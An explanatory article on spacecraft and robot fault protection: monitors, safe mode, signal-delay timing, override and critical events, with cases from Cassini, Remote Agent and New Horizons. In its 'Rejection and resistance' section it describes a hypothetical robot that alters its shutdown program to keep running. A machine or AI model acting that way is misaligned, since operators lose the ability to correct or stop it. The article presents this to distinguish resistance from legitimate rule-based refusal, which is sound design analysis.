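# Bounded autonomy and command override in robotic systems that detect faults

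## Faults, commands and the three decisions at issue

A robot or spacecraft that detects a fault in itself can act immediately on instructions its builders stored in it, or wait for people to decide what to do. Spacecraft engineers have faced this choice for decades, and a hypothetical case from the Cassini mission illustrates most of what makes it difficult.

Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, used helium from a high-pressure supply to keep its propellant tanks at the pressure its main engine needed. A valve opened to let more helium into the tanks, then closed. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, a 2005 paper from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, Morgan considers what would happen if such a valve failed to close. The pressure in the tanks would rise steeply and could become catastrophic before the first bad reading reached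 Earth, because the spacecraft's radio signals took well over an hour to arrive. Any command sent in reply would take just as long to reach the spacecraft. The valve never failed in this way, though a regulator in the same plumbing leaked after launch.

When a robot detects a fault, three questions are easy to confuse: whether it may act without asking, whether people can still override it afterwards, and whether it may refuse or prevent an override.

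In the stuck valve example, the spacecraft has to act without asking because nobody on Earth can learn of the problem in time. Engineers grant it bounded autonomy, which is permission to act without approval within limits that people set beforehand and can change. Once the pressure is under control, the people on the ground may want to undo what the software did, perhaps because the sensor was wrong and the valve was fine. They can do so only if the radio link works and the software still takes their orders. Whether the software should ever refuse such an order is a separate decision, and a designer can consistently let it act without approval while never allowing it to refuse an order.

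### Faults, failures and false alarms

A fault is a defect or wrong state in a machine that can lead to the loss of a function, and a failure is the loss itself. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft marked not for use before approval, defines failure as the "unacceptable performance of an intended function" and treats a fault as a cause of failure that lies inside the system. The same event can be a failure in one part of a system and a fault in the larger system. If grit stops a valve from closing, the grit is the fault and the valve's staying open is the failure. To the engineer responsible for the tanks, the open valve is the fault and a burst tank would be the failure. The handbook warns that people who confuse the terms write requirements that others misread.

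They also distinguish both words from "anomaly", which means unexpected performance. An odd power reading that doesn't harm the spacecraft is an anomaly but not a failure, whereas coolant running out on schedule is a failure even though it was expected.

Fault protection is everything on board and on the ground that detects faults and responds to them. On board, it consists mostly of monitors paired with responses. A monitor is a test that declares a fault, and a response is the stored set of actions that the test triggers. In the usual sequence, as Morgan describes it, the monitor compares a measurement with a preset threshold. If the measurement exceeds the threshold, the monitor may count how many times in a row this happens and request the response only when the count passes a preset number. Engineers call this counter a persistence filter, and one reason for it is to stop a momentary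 blip from triggering a response.

A false alarm occurs when a monitor declares a fault that does not exist. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes false alarms on the Cassini spacecraft, which had 192 electronic power switches that each tripped when the current through it seemed too high. Particles from space sometimes struck the circuit that checked the current, producing a high reading when the current was normal. Morgan had counted 33 such trips by the time of writing. One of them, in May 2005, affected the oscillator that the radio relied on, and the ground team briefly lost contact with the spacecraft.

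A monitor can only measure a machine's condition, and the measurement may be imprecise, late or corrupt. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a reliability practice from JPL, therefore describes the job as detecting and responding to "perceived" spacecraft faults. This matters for all three questions because a machine that acts alone or declines a command may be acting on a mistaken perception.

More checking reduces false alarms, but it takes time. Cassini's engineers later wrote a monitor that checked one switch per second and responded when it found the same switch tripped on three passes in a row. If a pass means a full round of all 192 switches, the monitor took about six to ten minutes to respond. That is fast enough for an instrument that has lost power, but it could be far too slow for a tank whose pressure is rising.

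The NASA handbook describes this as a race. On one side is the time to criticality, the interval between the first effect of a fault and the point at which the damage to the mission becomes irrevocable. On the other is the sum of all the delays in the protection: reading the sensor, moving the data, waiting out the persistence filter, choosing a response and carrying it out. The protection works only if

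detection time + decision time + response time < time to criticality.

The deadline for responding to a fault can fall long before anything visibly breaks. If a probe on its way to a planet leaks propellant, the deadline is when too little is left for its work in orbit, which may be months or years before anyone would notice the shortage in the mission's results. The time needed to involve people in the decision counts toward the total response time, and for a distant spacecraft it is a very large share.

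### Signal delay

The uplink is the radio path for commands to a spacecraft, and the downlink is the path for its data to the ground. Signals on both travel at the speed of light, which NASA's *Basics of Spaceflight* gives as 299,792 kilometres per second. The table shows the one-way delay for four locations and the shortest possible time between a fault and the arrival of a command from Earth in reply, assuming the people on the ground need no time to think.

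| Location | One-way delay | Fault to earliest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, 400 km overhead | about 0.001 seconds | about 0.003 seconds |
| The Moon | about 1.3 seconds | about 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 45 minutes |
| Saturn | about 83 minutes | about 2 hours 46 minutes |

The figure for the Moon is calculated from Northwestern University's *Communications System*, a teaching page on the Deep Space 1 probe, which gives one light-second as about three quarters of the distance to the Moon. NASA's *Space Communications* gives a delay of four to 24 minutes for Mars, but the distances on the same page (35 million miles at the closest and 250 million at the farthest) give the slightly lower numbers in the table. The value for Saturn comes from NASA's *End of Mission Timeline* and applies to Cassini's last signal, on 15 September 2017; the delay changes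 as the planets move.

Diagnosis also takes time. Morgan describes ground teams who compare hundreds of items of spacecraft data with archived records and design documents before they can propose a remedy. For a complicated fault, this work may take much longer than the signal delay, even at Saturn. In low orbit the signal delay hardly matters, so the case for letting a satellite act alone has to rest on slow human diagnosis or on the hours when nobody is in contact with it.

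### Safe mode, override and shutdown

Many responses do not try to repair anything. They put the spacecraft into safe mode, a simple, stable state in which it drops its activities, protects itself and waits for commands. Cook (2010), in *Engineers assessing Cassini spacecraft*, reports one such entry: in November 2010 Cassini stopped sending science data and sent only information about its own condition. Its software put it into this state whenever it detected a condition that required action from controllers on the ground. Safe mode is thus a peculiar use of autonomy, since the machine acts without approval in order to hand the decision back. (The steps it takes on the way belong to a later section, as do the rules for which responses a spacecraft may carry out alone.)

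Handing the decision back to operators works only if the machine can still receive their answer. Commandability is its ability to receive and carry out their commands. A spacecraft can lose it because a receiver breaks, its antenna points the wrong way, or somebody on the ground makes a mistake. Morgan gives the example of a command that accidentally switches off a radio device.

An override is a person's command that replaces or cancels a machine's decision. It can be as small as turning an instrument back on after a fault response has turned it off, or it can change the fault protection itself. On JPL spacecraft, each monitor and response has a software flag that lets operators enable or disable it during the mission, so they can withdraw its permission to act as well as cancel a particular action.

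A shutdown override stops the machine, or part of it, completely. This is often the safest command on the ground, but it may be the most dangerous for a spacecraft, which cannot keep itself warm or pointed at Earth without power. Morgan notes that a spacecraft with frozen propellant cannot manoeuvre, so it eventually drifts out of alignment with Earth and loses contact. Operators usually want a spacecraft in trouble to enter safe mode, which keeps the heaters, computer and receiver running.

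It also matters who can override the system. The NASA handbook distinguishes automation, the allocation of a task to a machine instead of a human, from autonomy, which describes where decisions are made relative to some other place. A capsule whose crew make every decision is autonomous from mission control but not from the crew. NASA uses the word in this sense for crewed systems, calling a system autonomous if it can operate independently of anything on Earth. An autonomous vehicle may therefore still have a human in charge.

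### Rejection and resistance

A machine may fail to carry out a command for several reasons, and two of them need separate names.

Rejection means declining a command under a rule that the operators set and can change. Suppose a spacecraft's operators have written a rule against switching off its only working receiver, and a sequence of commands from the ground mistakenly includes an instruction to do so. The software declines that instruction and reports the refusal. If the operators do want the receiver off, they can remove the rule and send the command again.

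Resistance means acting to prevent the operators' override or shutdown from taking effect. A robot ordered to power down would be resisting if it altered the program that carries out such orders and so kept running.

In both examples a command goes unexecuted, and someone who saw only that moment could not tell them apart. They differ in what the operators can do next. After a rejection, the operators still have a way to get the command executed, and they know what it is because they built it, whereas after successful resistance they have lost some of the control they had before. An engineer can apply this test without deciding whether the machine wants something. If the operators can no longer change a rule, a refusal under it is not rejection in this sense, even if they wrote the rule, and in practice it affects them in much the same way as resistance.

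Two other situations can look like a refused command but are not. A spacecraft with a dead receiver does not respond to commands because it has lost commandability. An order to leave a valve open may reach a spacecraft at Saturn an hour after its software has closed the valve. In that case the order arrived too late, and the operators can send another.

### Spacecraft as a precedent

Signal delay is the best-known reason spacecraft engineers had to answer these questions early, and gaps in contact are another. A satellite in low orbit without a relay can talk to the ground only while it passes over a station. Distant craft have to share a few large antennas, and Morgan points out that antenna time and round-the-clock staff are costly. The two problems combine at the edge of the solar system. In July 2011 a signal took about 16 hours to reach Voyager 1, while a scheduled antenna session lasted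 about nine hours, so the team typically had to wait until the next day or the day after to find out whether a command had worked.

Spacecraft also "cannot be returned to the hangar for repairs", as Morgan puts it. Controllers can send new software but cannot replace a broken valve. A wrong response to a fault, or none at all, may therefore end the mission. This has forced engineers to write down, in advance and in detail, what the spacecraft may do alone and how people regain control. Few other fields have comparable documents, which is the main reason to begin with spacecraft.

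Some of this applies directly to robots on the ground, because a person close to a machine may still be unable to respond to a failure in time. The NASA handbook notes that a vehicle has to be autonomous even from the crew on board when they cannot respond quickly enough to a failure. A person standing next to an industrial arm may also be too slow.

Much else about spacecraft fault protection does not carry over to ground robots. An uncrewed probe's fault protection guards the probe and its mission, and there are no bystanders for a bad response to hurt. Safe mode also depends on waiting being usually harmless, but a car that stops in traffic or a robot that freezes while lifting a patient has not reached a safe state. Ground robots do have the advantage that somebody can often reach the controls. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a teaching page, describes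 partly automated cars in which the driver must be able to take full control at any time, a requirement that would make no sense for a probe at Saturn.

Authority is also simpler in space, at least for a robotic mission. Commands come from a trained team over a channel that few others can use, whereas a robot in a hospital or a shop may hear instructions from anyone within earshot, some of whom have no right to give them. The software also differs. Engineers wrote out Cassini's responses as instructions, so a reviewer could read them and check what each would do, but there is no such list to review for a robot that takes its next action from a language model's output.

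## Which fault responses need no approval

In 1995, JPL wrote down its rule for onboard fault responses in a reliability practice, published by NASA, that lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as the programmes that used it. Designers put a response on board only if ground controllers cannot feasibly or practically respond, or if a response is needed within two weeks of detecting the failure. Ground controllers handle every other recovery. Even when the spacecraft acts alone, they still work out what failed and, if necessary, return the spacecraft to normal operations.

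The practice doesn't explain why the limit is two weeks, but it also requires a response to keep the spacecraft safe and able to receive commands for at least two weeks after an anomaly. Read together, the two requirements give controllers roughly the same time to respond whether the fault is slow or the software has already contained it. Morgan later restated the rule with a "pre-defined period" instead of two weeks, which lets each mission set the length.

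Engineers can separate response from diagnosis because many responses work even when the cause is unknown. For example, the Cassini spacecraft ran on three radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. A short circuit in one of them could have lowered the voltage throughout the spacecraft. The main computer might then have lost power before it could run any response, so the power subsystem acted first. When the voltage stayed too low for long enough, the subsystem isolated all three generators, cut off non-essential equipment, restored the voltage, switched on the essential equipment and set flags to record the event. The computer then restarted, read the flags, reconnected the healthy generators and put the spacecraft into safe mode. None of these steps required knowing why the generator had shorted, so controllers could investigate the cause afterwards.

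The rule also has a narrow scope. To keep the software simple, JPL did not require onboard protection against sabotage or operator error, and usually did not require it against design errors. At a minimum, designers could assume that each fault would occur only after the response to the previous one had finished.

### The timing test

Leaving the two-week figure aside, a fault can wait for people if

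time to irreversible harm > wait for contact + downlink delay + diagnosis + wait to transmit + uplink delay.

Suppose a heater fails and the propellant will freeze in 30 hours. The table shows the calculation of the right-hand side for a satellite in low orbit and for a spacecraft at Mars near its greatest distance from Earth. The signal delays are real, and the other figures are invented but plausible.

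| Step | Low orbit | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next contact | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Data travel to Earth | about 0.001 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Controllers diagnose the fault and choose a command | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| Wait for the next chance to transmit | 2 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Command travels to the spacecraft | about 0.001 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Total | 18 hours | 40 hours 22 minutes |

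In low orbit, a command from the ground arrives 12 hours before the propellant would freeze. At Mars, the propellant freezes about ten hours before the command arrives, so the spacecraft has to respond on its own. Signal travel accounts for only 44 minutes of the total delay at Mars, so the command would arrive too late even if the signal were instantaneous.

JPL's rule would put this response on board in both places, since 30 hours is well under two weeks. The rule gives the machine more autonomy than the inequality alone would, probably to leave margin because an antenna may break down or the first diagnosis may be wrong. The drawback of this margin is that each additional monitor can raise false alarms.

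At Mars, two weeks is sometimes too short. Roughly every 26 months, the planet passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and controllers suspend commanding for about two weeks. If the heater failed as that period began, the reply would take nearly 16 days. *Space segment operability* (2025), the current standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), recommends that a deep-space craft be able to survive in safe mode without contact for the longest such period plus ten days, or about 24 days at Mars.

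The European standard also has each mission set a minimum reaction time for its controllers, and it forbids spacecraft designs that need a response from them sooner. The spacecraft itself must therefore handle any fault that cannot wait that long.

### Limits on a delegated response

Responses that need no approval are still restricted in when they may start, how far they may go and what they must leave alone. JPL allows a response only if the spacecraft's performance is unacceptable or there is a significant risk to the mission or to a subsystem. ECSS forbids fault protection from acting on a single sample of a measurement, so designers have to use either repeated samples or more than one sensor. They usually meet this requirement with a persistence filter. Morgan notes that the filter can also allow for constraints on turning on equipment and let another monitor detect the fault first.

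A response should begin with its mildest action. JPL asks for several levels of response where possible, in order of increasing severity. The European standard lists possible early steps: repeat the command, read back the result, switch to backup equipment, and wait before turning the failed unit off. But if a failure endangers the whole spacecraft, such as a unit draining power that everything else needs, the standard has the software disable the unit or switch it off without trying the milder steps first.

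Responses also have to stop. On JPL spacecraft, a response eventually disables itself after its last action, because a false alarm could otherwise keep it running forever. Morgan notes one exception, the response to a loss of commands from Earth, which repeats until a command gets through. If that response stopped, nobody could reach the spacecraft to restart it. ECSS requires designers to prevent a similar loop, endless switching between a main unit and its backup.

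The last restriction keeps operators in control of what happens next. A response that cancels a stored sequence of activities may not restart it by itself, unless the sequence contains a critical event (covered in the next section). A sequence of observations depends on the instruments being on and the spacecraft pointing in a certain direction, and a fault response may change both. JPL limits the disruption by letting a response and a sequence run at the same time when neither would interfere with the other.

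These measures limit the harm from mistakes but don't prevent them. NASA allows for this by requiring that a response triggered by mistake not endanger the spacecraft or its mission, though during critical events this is only a goal. JPL also guards against mistakes that would be harmful without being dangerous. It requires independent detections to agree before a response starts if a bad sensor could trigger it falsely and the false trigger would cut the downlink, make an irreversible hardware swap, use a large amount of propellant or another consumable, or cancel a critical sequence.

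### False alarms and redundant detection

A short calculation shows why agreement matters so much. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of every 1,000, and a monitor detects it 99% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, of which the monitor catches 99. There will also be 99,900 checks with no fault, and these produce 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

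99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The monitor gets most checks right, but real faults are so rare that false alarms outnumber them by about ten to one.

Now add a second monitor with the same error rates, and respond only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will detect about 98 of the 100 faults, and both will be wrong together in only about 10 of the 99,900 healthy checks. The chance of a real fault becomes

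98 / (98 + 10) ≈ 91%.

The price is that the pair misses about two faults in 100, where a single monitor missed one.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the two monitors raise false alarms independently. Suppose they share a power supply, and when one raises a false alarm, the other does so 10% of the time instead of 1%. Both will then raise a false alarm about 100 times, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls to about 50%. A persistence filter cannot substitute for a second sensor for the same reason, because a broken sensor can return the same wrong reading five times in a row.

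The 9% and 91% also depend on the assumed fault rate, so they are not measured properties of a real spacecraft. If the fault were ten times as common, a single alarm would be right half the time. NASA's draft handbook warns that engineers often and significantly underestimate both fault probabilities and the uncertainty in them. It also advises against using such probabilities alone to choose which faults to protect against, because the faults that occur in flight are often ones that engineers had rated unlikely or had not considered.

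A 9% chance that the fault is real may still justify acting. If *C* is the loss from a false response, *L* is the loss from an unanswered fault, and the response reliably prevents *L*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). When a false response would lose one day of science and an unanswered fault would lose the equivalent of 100 days, the threshold is about 1%, so one alarm is enough. If the response instead gives up a backup unit worth 20 days, the threshold rises to about 17%, so the software should wait for the second monitor. JPL's requirement for redundant detection before severe actions follows the same logic, though its practice does not include this formula.

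### Scales of autonomy

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), which the 2025 standard replaced, defined two levels of autonomy for handling faults. At level F1, the spacecraft identifies and reports the anomaly, isolates the failed equipment and puts itself into a safe state. At F2, it also restores a normal configuration and resumes its mission. Outside critical events, JPL's rule is close to F1 because it leaves the return to normal operations to ground controllers.

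The 2025 edition drops F1 and F2 and instead sets requirements for particular functions. For instance, the ground controls recovery from safe mode, while lower-level recovery actions run without the ground as each mission needs. The edition keeps a separate four-level scale for normal operations, from real-time ground control to onboard replanning to meet goals. A spacecraft can therefore rank high on that scale and still have to wait for people after a serious fault.

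*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a newer scale that rates the whole spacecraft with one number. Its six levels are modelled on those for cars and aircraft. The table shows what each level allows when something goes wrong and, for the top two levels, the wider authority each grants.

| Level | What the onboard software may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Enter safe mode after an anomaly; the ground does all the analysis |
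| 1 | Report its own assessment of its condition, with little or no ability to act |
| 2 | Forecast risks and devise remedies, which operators must initiate |
| 3 | Carry out its remedies without approval |
| 4 | Also carry out its own mission plans and report the results |
| 5 | Also set its own mission parameters, with occasional oversight |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is the most relevant to approval, but Cassini is hard to place on either side of it. Its software could disconnect a generator without approval, which goes beyond both the safe-mode entry at level 0 and the "no authority to act" of level 2. But engineers had written that remedy years earlier, and the software did not devise it. On this scale, planning ability and permission to act rise together, whereas conventional fault protection has a good deal of permission and almost no planning ability.

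A single autonomy level also averages over parts of the machine that have very different authority. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, describe a solar array that corrects its own pointing when its current drops, without continual involvement from outside the loop. Such a loop can run on a spacecraft that makes every science observation on command from the ground. Baker and colleagues argue for building autonomy into every subsystem this way, and the resulting spacecraft would have many levels of autonomy at once.

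Autonomy scales can also leave out the difficulty of the job. In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) reviewed scales from other fields, found that none made complexity explicit, and left the issue for later work. They reproduce a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that scores the mission, the environment and the amount of human interaction separately. Under that framework, a machine that needs people 5% of the time on a simple task would score quite differently from a machine that needs them 5% of the time on a dangerous task.

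The scale's six levels don't specify whether operators can cancel what the software has done. Operators may have more control over a level 4 spacecraft that obeys an override than over a level 3 spacecraft that doesn't. The scale's creators intend it for education and for talking to lawmakers and the public, and they concede that it offers "little help to designers or builders".

### Automatic flight termination

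Most of the limits above assume that a mistaken response leaves something to recover, but automatic flight termination destroys the vehicle. A rocket that veers off course can threaten people on the ground within seconds. Traditionally, safety officers tracked the rocket and sent any destruct command by radio. In an automatic system, people define the permitted flight region and the termination rules before launch. Onboard computers then check the rocket's position and motion against those rules and terminate the flight if the rocket breaks one.

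Flight termination fails several of JPL's tests for an ordinary response. A false alarm is a disaster for the mission, the rule allows no milder first step, and no controller can restore the vehicle afterwards. The case for delegating it depends on the timing inequality and on who bears the loss. In the cost formula, *C* is a rocket and its cargo, while *L* may include the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. Baker and Phillips list survival first among the purposes of an autonomous system, but they allow a larger system to sacrifice a part of itself, as when a fuse blows to save a circuit. Flight termination sacrifices the entire vehicle on the same principle.

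Where a foreseeable failure could cause the most casualties, US launch-licensing rules require a flight safety system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. People still make the decision, but before launch, when they write and approve the rules the system follows. If the system has no command link, nobody can override it in flight.

On the first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket, on 20 April 2023, the vehicle lost engines, deviated from its path and began to tumble. According to SpaceX, the automatic system issued the destruct command and the charges fired, but the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay, which Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds. Detection and decision had both worked, so the weakness was in the last part of the chain. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses US launches, closed the investigation that September with 63 corrective actions,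 including further analysis and testing of the flight safety system. For any delegated response, the response time in the inequality has to include the time until the action takes effect. A test that ends when the command is issued will miss a delay like this one.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, software that worked out its own remedies for faults instead of carrying out stored ones. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed the software, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week. Its planner turned goals sent from the ground into a schedule of activities, and its executive broke the schedule into commands and ran them. A diagnostic program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer which component had failed and suggest a recovery.

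The team tested Remote Agent with simulated faults on healthy hardware. When a camera appeared to be stuck on, the planner produced a new plan that allowed for it. When an electronics unit stopped communicating, Remote Agent restored it with a reset. It also identified a bad sensor as the source of a contradictory switch reading. When a thruster appeared to be stuck closed, it changed to a way of controlling the spacecraft's orientation that did not need that thruster.

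The real fault was in Remote Agent. On the second day, controllers noticed that it had not turned off the ion engine on schedule. One part of the executive had checked whether an event had occurred, found that it had not, and prepared to wait for it. The event occurred in the brief gap between the check and the wait, so the program waited for something that had already happened, and the plan stopped. The deadlock depended on exact timing and had not appeared in ground tests.

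The controllers stopped the experiment and took back control. The team found the cause within hours, judged it unlikely to recur and chose not to patch the software in flight. They wrote a shorter scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and Remote Agent completed it on 21 May.

Stopping Remote Agent was easy because the project had kept Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection in place, and either that protection or the ground could disable Remote Agent with a single command. An ion engine pushes with less than a tenth of a newton, so the extra hours of thrust did little harm and people had plenty of time to respond. The same deadlock during the heater failure at Mars could have led to the loss of the mission's propellant. The experiment is good evidence that software can diagnose and recover from faults that engineers have modelled. It also supports keeping a simpler system that can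 override that software, especially since the deadlock was a design error, which JPL's rule does not usually require fault protection to cover.

### Learned recovery

Engineers wrote the model that Remote Agent reasoned from, whereas a learned system would get its recovery behaviour from training, and a language model might compose a remedy from a description of the fault. Applying the 2025 spacecraft levels could be one way to limit such software, although Baker and Phillips do not assume that autonomy needs AI. At level 2 the software proposes a remedy, which operators evaluate, can modify and decide whether to use, while at level 3 the software carries out the remedy itself.

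Level 2 could help even with an urgent fault, although people still have to approve the remedy. In the Mars example, suppose the antenna session lasts eight hours and the spacecraft sends a proposed remedy with its first report of the heater failure. If controllers can check the proposal in four hours, they can reply in the same session, and the command arrives less than 21 hours after the fault, soon enough to save the propellant. However, controllers who are short of time may approve a plausible remedy without checking it properly, in which case their approval adds little protection.

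At level 3, the difficulty is the range of actions available to the software. ECSS requires that onboard control procedures be able to send any command that the ground can send, so the set of available commands does not limit the software's authority. More restrictive clauses require that the final configuration after a fault response and the maximum duration of a reconfiguration be deterministic, and that the spacecraft remain safe even if an autonomous recovery action fails. Software that chose from a list of tested responses could probably meet these requirements, even if it used a trained model to choose. Meeting them would be much harder for a language model that wrote new command sequences, because engineers could not examine every end state beforehand.

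Some designers treat learning separately from autonomy. Baker and Phillips's review includes a four-level scale from a NATO industrial advisory group that puts autonomous systems that learn one level above those that don't. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips propose spreading authority through a hierarchy in which a higher element can override the goals and tasks of a lower one. In principle, a simple, fixed program could then supervise a learned one, much as ordinary fault protection oversaw Remote Agent.

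There is much less flight evidence than there are proposals. Baker and Phillips's two papers on levels define categories but report no trials, in flight or in simulation. In October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg turned the small satellite InnoCube in orbit using a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The controller had learned in simulation, so the flight showed that such training can carry over to real hardware. However, the test covered pointing and did not include recovery from a fault.

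Recovery is especially hard to test in simulation because someone has to choose which faults to simulate. The main attraction of a learned system is that it might cope with a fault nobody foresaw, and simulating foreseen faults does little to test that. For unknown faults, NASA's draft handbook instead recommends giving every critical active function a safety net that responds to the loss of the function without first identifying the cause. It warns that safety nets can respond wrongly when several failures happen together.

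## Safe mode and the events that may not be interrupted

Cassini's response to a shorted generator ended with the spacecraft in safe mode. Safe mode is a program on the main computer, so the power subsystem first had to isolate the generators, shed loads and restore the voltage. Morgan notes that it had to do this quickly because the computers needed power to keep their memory.

Once the computer was running again, the safe mode response did the rest. In outline, it:

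1. cancelled the sequence of activities then running;
2. switched off the instruments and other non-essential equipment;
3. turned the spacecraft to a position that kept its temperatures safe;
4. selected the main radio units, low data rates in both directions and a low-gain antenna;
5. left the spacecraft waiting for commands.

The antenna change trades speed for coverage. A high-gain antenna concentrates the signal into a narrow beam and has to point almost exactly at Earth. A low-gain antenna covers a wide area, so controllers can reach a spacecraft that points only roughly toward Earth, but they have to send commands slowly.

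*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, 2007) describes a probe to Pluto whose low-gain antennas work only up to about as far from Earth as the Sun is. Farther away, the probe's first safe mode points the main dish at Earth and drops to emergency rates of about 8 bits per second for commands and 10 for data. At that data rate, a report of 1,000 characters takes about 13 minutes to send.

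New Horizons has a second safe mode for when that one fails, perhaps because the spacecraft can no longer locate Earth. It points the dish at the Sun, which is easy to find, and sends a tone that signals a critical fault. Controllers can still reach the spacecraft because, seen from Pluto, Earth is never more than about two degrees from the Sun, and the probe's medium-gain antenna works up to four degrees off its axis.

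### Hardware, uplink, downlink

Safing has three aims, and a fault can put them in conflict. The 1995 JPL practice published by NASA ranks them:

1. a safe state for the hardware;
2. an uplink;
3. a downlink.

Hardware comes first because people can restore a lost radio link later, but they cannot repair a burnt-out receiver. But the practice also requires the spacecraft to provide an uplink in the long term. For example, a response may turn the antenna away from Earth for a while to cool an overheating unit, but it must eventually turn the antenna back.

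Uplink comes before downlink because controllers can do more with it. Even if they receive no signal, they can command the spacecraft to switch to its backup transmitter and then listen for a reply, whereas with downlink alone they can only monitor it. Receiving also uses less power than transmitting, so turning off the transmitter saves much more when power is short. A command receiver on New Horizons uses about 4 watts, while running a second transmitter amplifier takes another 31, on a spacecraft with roughly 200 watts in total.

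JPL allows some safing responses to drop the downlink after certain failures. A later set of design principles, which NASA's *Initialization* reproduces, requires at least a basic radio signal in safe mode. The signal can be intermittent, but its timing must be predictable so that controllers know when to listen.

Safing therefore stops the machine without switching it off, so operators can still command it. New Horizons has this distinction built into its wiring. When the voltage falls below a set point, the power unit cuts off only the non-critical equipment. The main command receiver and its spare both count as critical and are on by default. Turning off a spare requires separate permissions in software and hardware.

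Controllers also need to know what happened while they were out of contact. JPL requires the spacecraft to record which monitors and responses have been active and when, and to prevent a fault response from overwriting that record. Without the record, controllers would have to guess at a remedy, and a wrong one could do more harm than the fault.

### The cost of safing

Safe mode is a routine event. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports, for example, that the Juno probe put itself into safe mode around its 71st close approach to Jupiter and had recovered by 10 April.

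Spacecraft lose about 4% of their operating time to safe mode, or about two weeks a year, according to the best available estimate. Amini, Chien and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems*, take this figure from a 2018 study by Imken and colleagues. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, describes the data behind that study, which cover 240 entries into safe mode by 21 interplanetary spacecraft launched from 1989 onwards. Amini and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on lost time because some anomalies restrict a spacecraft's work without triggering safe mode.

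They also estimate that software able to diagnose faults and replan on board could avoid about half of all safings and save a week a year. That is half of the two weeks lost, so they seem to assume that the avoidable safings last as long as the others. The estimate comes from an analysis of past events, not a flight test, and their paper argues for more onboard autonomy.

Safing can take away thrusting time as well as observing time. Pujari was interested in spacecraft with solar electric engines, which push so gently that they may have to run for weeks or months at a stretch. Each safing stops the engine and puts the spacecraft further behind schedule, so designers need to include a margin for the thrust they expect to lose.

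Safe mode can also be defective. NASA's Lewis satellite, launched in 1997, was lost soon after reaching orbit, and the investigation board blamed a technically flawed safe mode in its attitude control system. The board added that the operators had relied on this unproven mode and had not monitored the satellite adequately. (The SOHO observatory's troubles in safe mode, in 1998, belong to a later section.)

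After the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt every copy of its file system at once, because the copies were identical. If the computer had then needed those files to enter safe mode, the mission could have failed. JPL's principles therefore call for a minimal start-up configuration that leaves out the riskier parts of the system, and some missions have carried a separate version of the flight software that could run without any file system. The principles also require the spacecraft to keep detecting faults in safe mode.

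### When completion comes before safety

Safing works only if the spacecraft has time to wait. During a critical event it does not, so JPL reverses its usual rule. Fault protection must ensure that the event is completed on time, and the spacecraft's safety has lower priority until the event is over.

Cassini's arrival at Saturn on 1 July 2004 was such an event. The spacecraft had to fire its main engine for about 96 minutes to slow down enough for Saturn's gravity to capture it, and its signals took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had stopped in the first minute, controllers would have found out with about 11 minutes of the planned burn left, and their reply would have arrived more than an hour after the burn should have ended. If the software had responded with an ordinary safing, a healthy spacecraft would have flown past Saturn. Cassini carried a second main engine, but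 someone had to authorize the software to switch to it and continue the burn.

The exception can be justified with a simple comparison. Let *V* be the value of the mission if the event succeeds, *R* the value that remains if the spacecraft stops and survives, and *s* the probability that it can complete the event despite the alarm. If a failed attempt would lose everything, carrying on is better when

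*s* > *R* / *V*.

If flying past the planet would still yield 10% of the mission's value, the spacecraft should carry on even with a 15% chance of success. If it could try again next year and keep 90% of the value, it should stop unless its chance of success is above 90%. False alarms raise this chance, *s*, because a spacecraft with nothing wrong with it will probably finish the job. These numbers are invented, and JPL does not use the formula, but the formula shows why the same fault can require opposite responses on two missions.

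Under JPL's rule, the software still responds to faults during a critical event, but the response aims to restore whatever the event needs rather than to reach a quiet state. An ordinary sequence of stored commands stays cancelled after a fault response stops it, but Morgan explains that a critical sequence only pauses until the response has finished. If a computer crashes during the event, the principles that NASA reproduces allow a spacecraft with one computer to restart it and carry on, and a spacecraft with several to ignore the failed one and rely on the rest.

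People authorize all this beforehand, in the commands they send up. Under the 1995 practice, each fault response should have two switches where possible. A stored sequence operates one, and controllers or the fault protection itself operate the other. A sequence for orbit insertion can therefore disable a troublesome monitor during the burn and re-enable it afterwards. JPL asks engineers to do this sparingly and aims to keep monitors and responses enabled for the entire mission, because each change could leave the protection in the wrong state.

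### New Horizons at Pluto

Fountain and colleagues explain that when New Horizons is in its normal state, the software responds to a critical fault, such as a restart of the main computer, by putting the spacecraft into safe mode. In the encounter state, which is used for the mission's critical event, the Pluto flyby, the software tries to correct the fault and remains in that state so that the instruments can keep collecting data. A radio signal from Pluto takes about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so the observations closest to the planet would be over long before anyone could reply.

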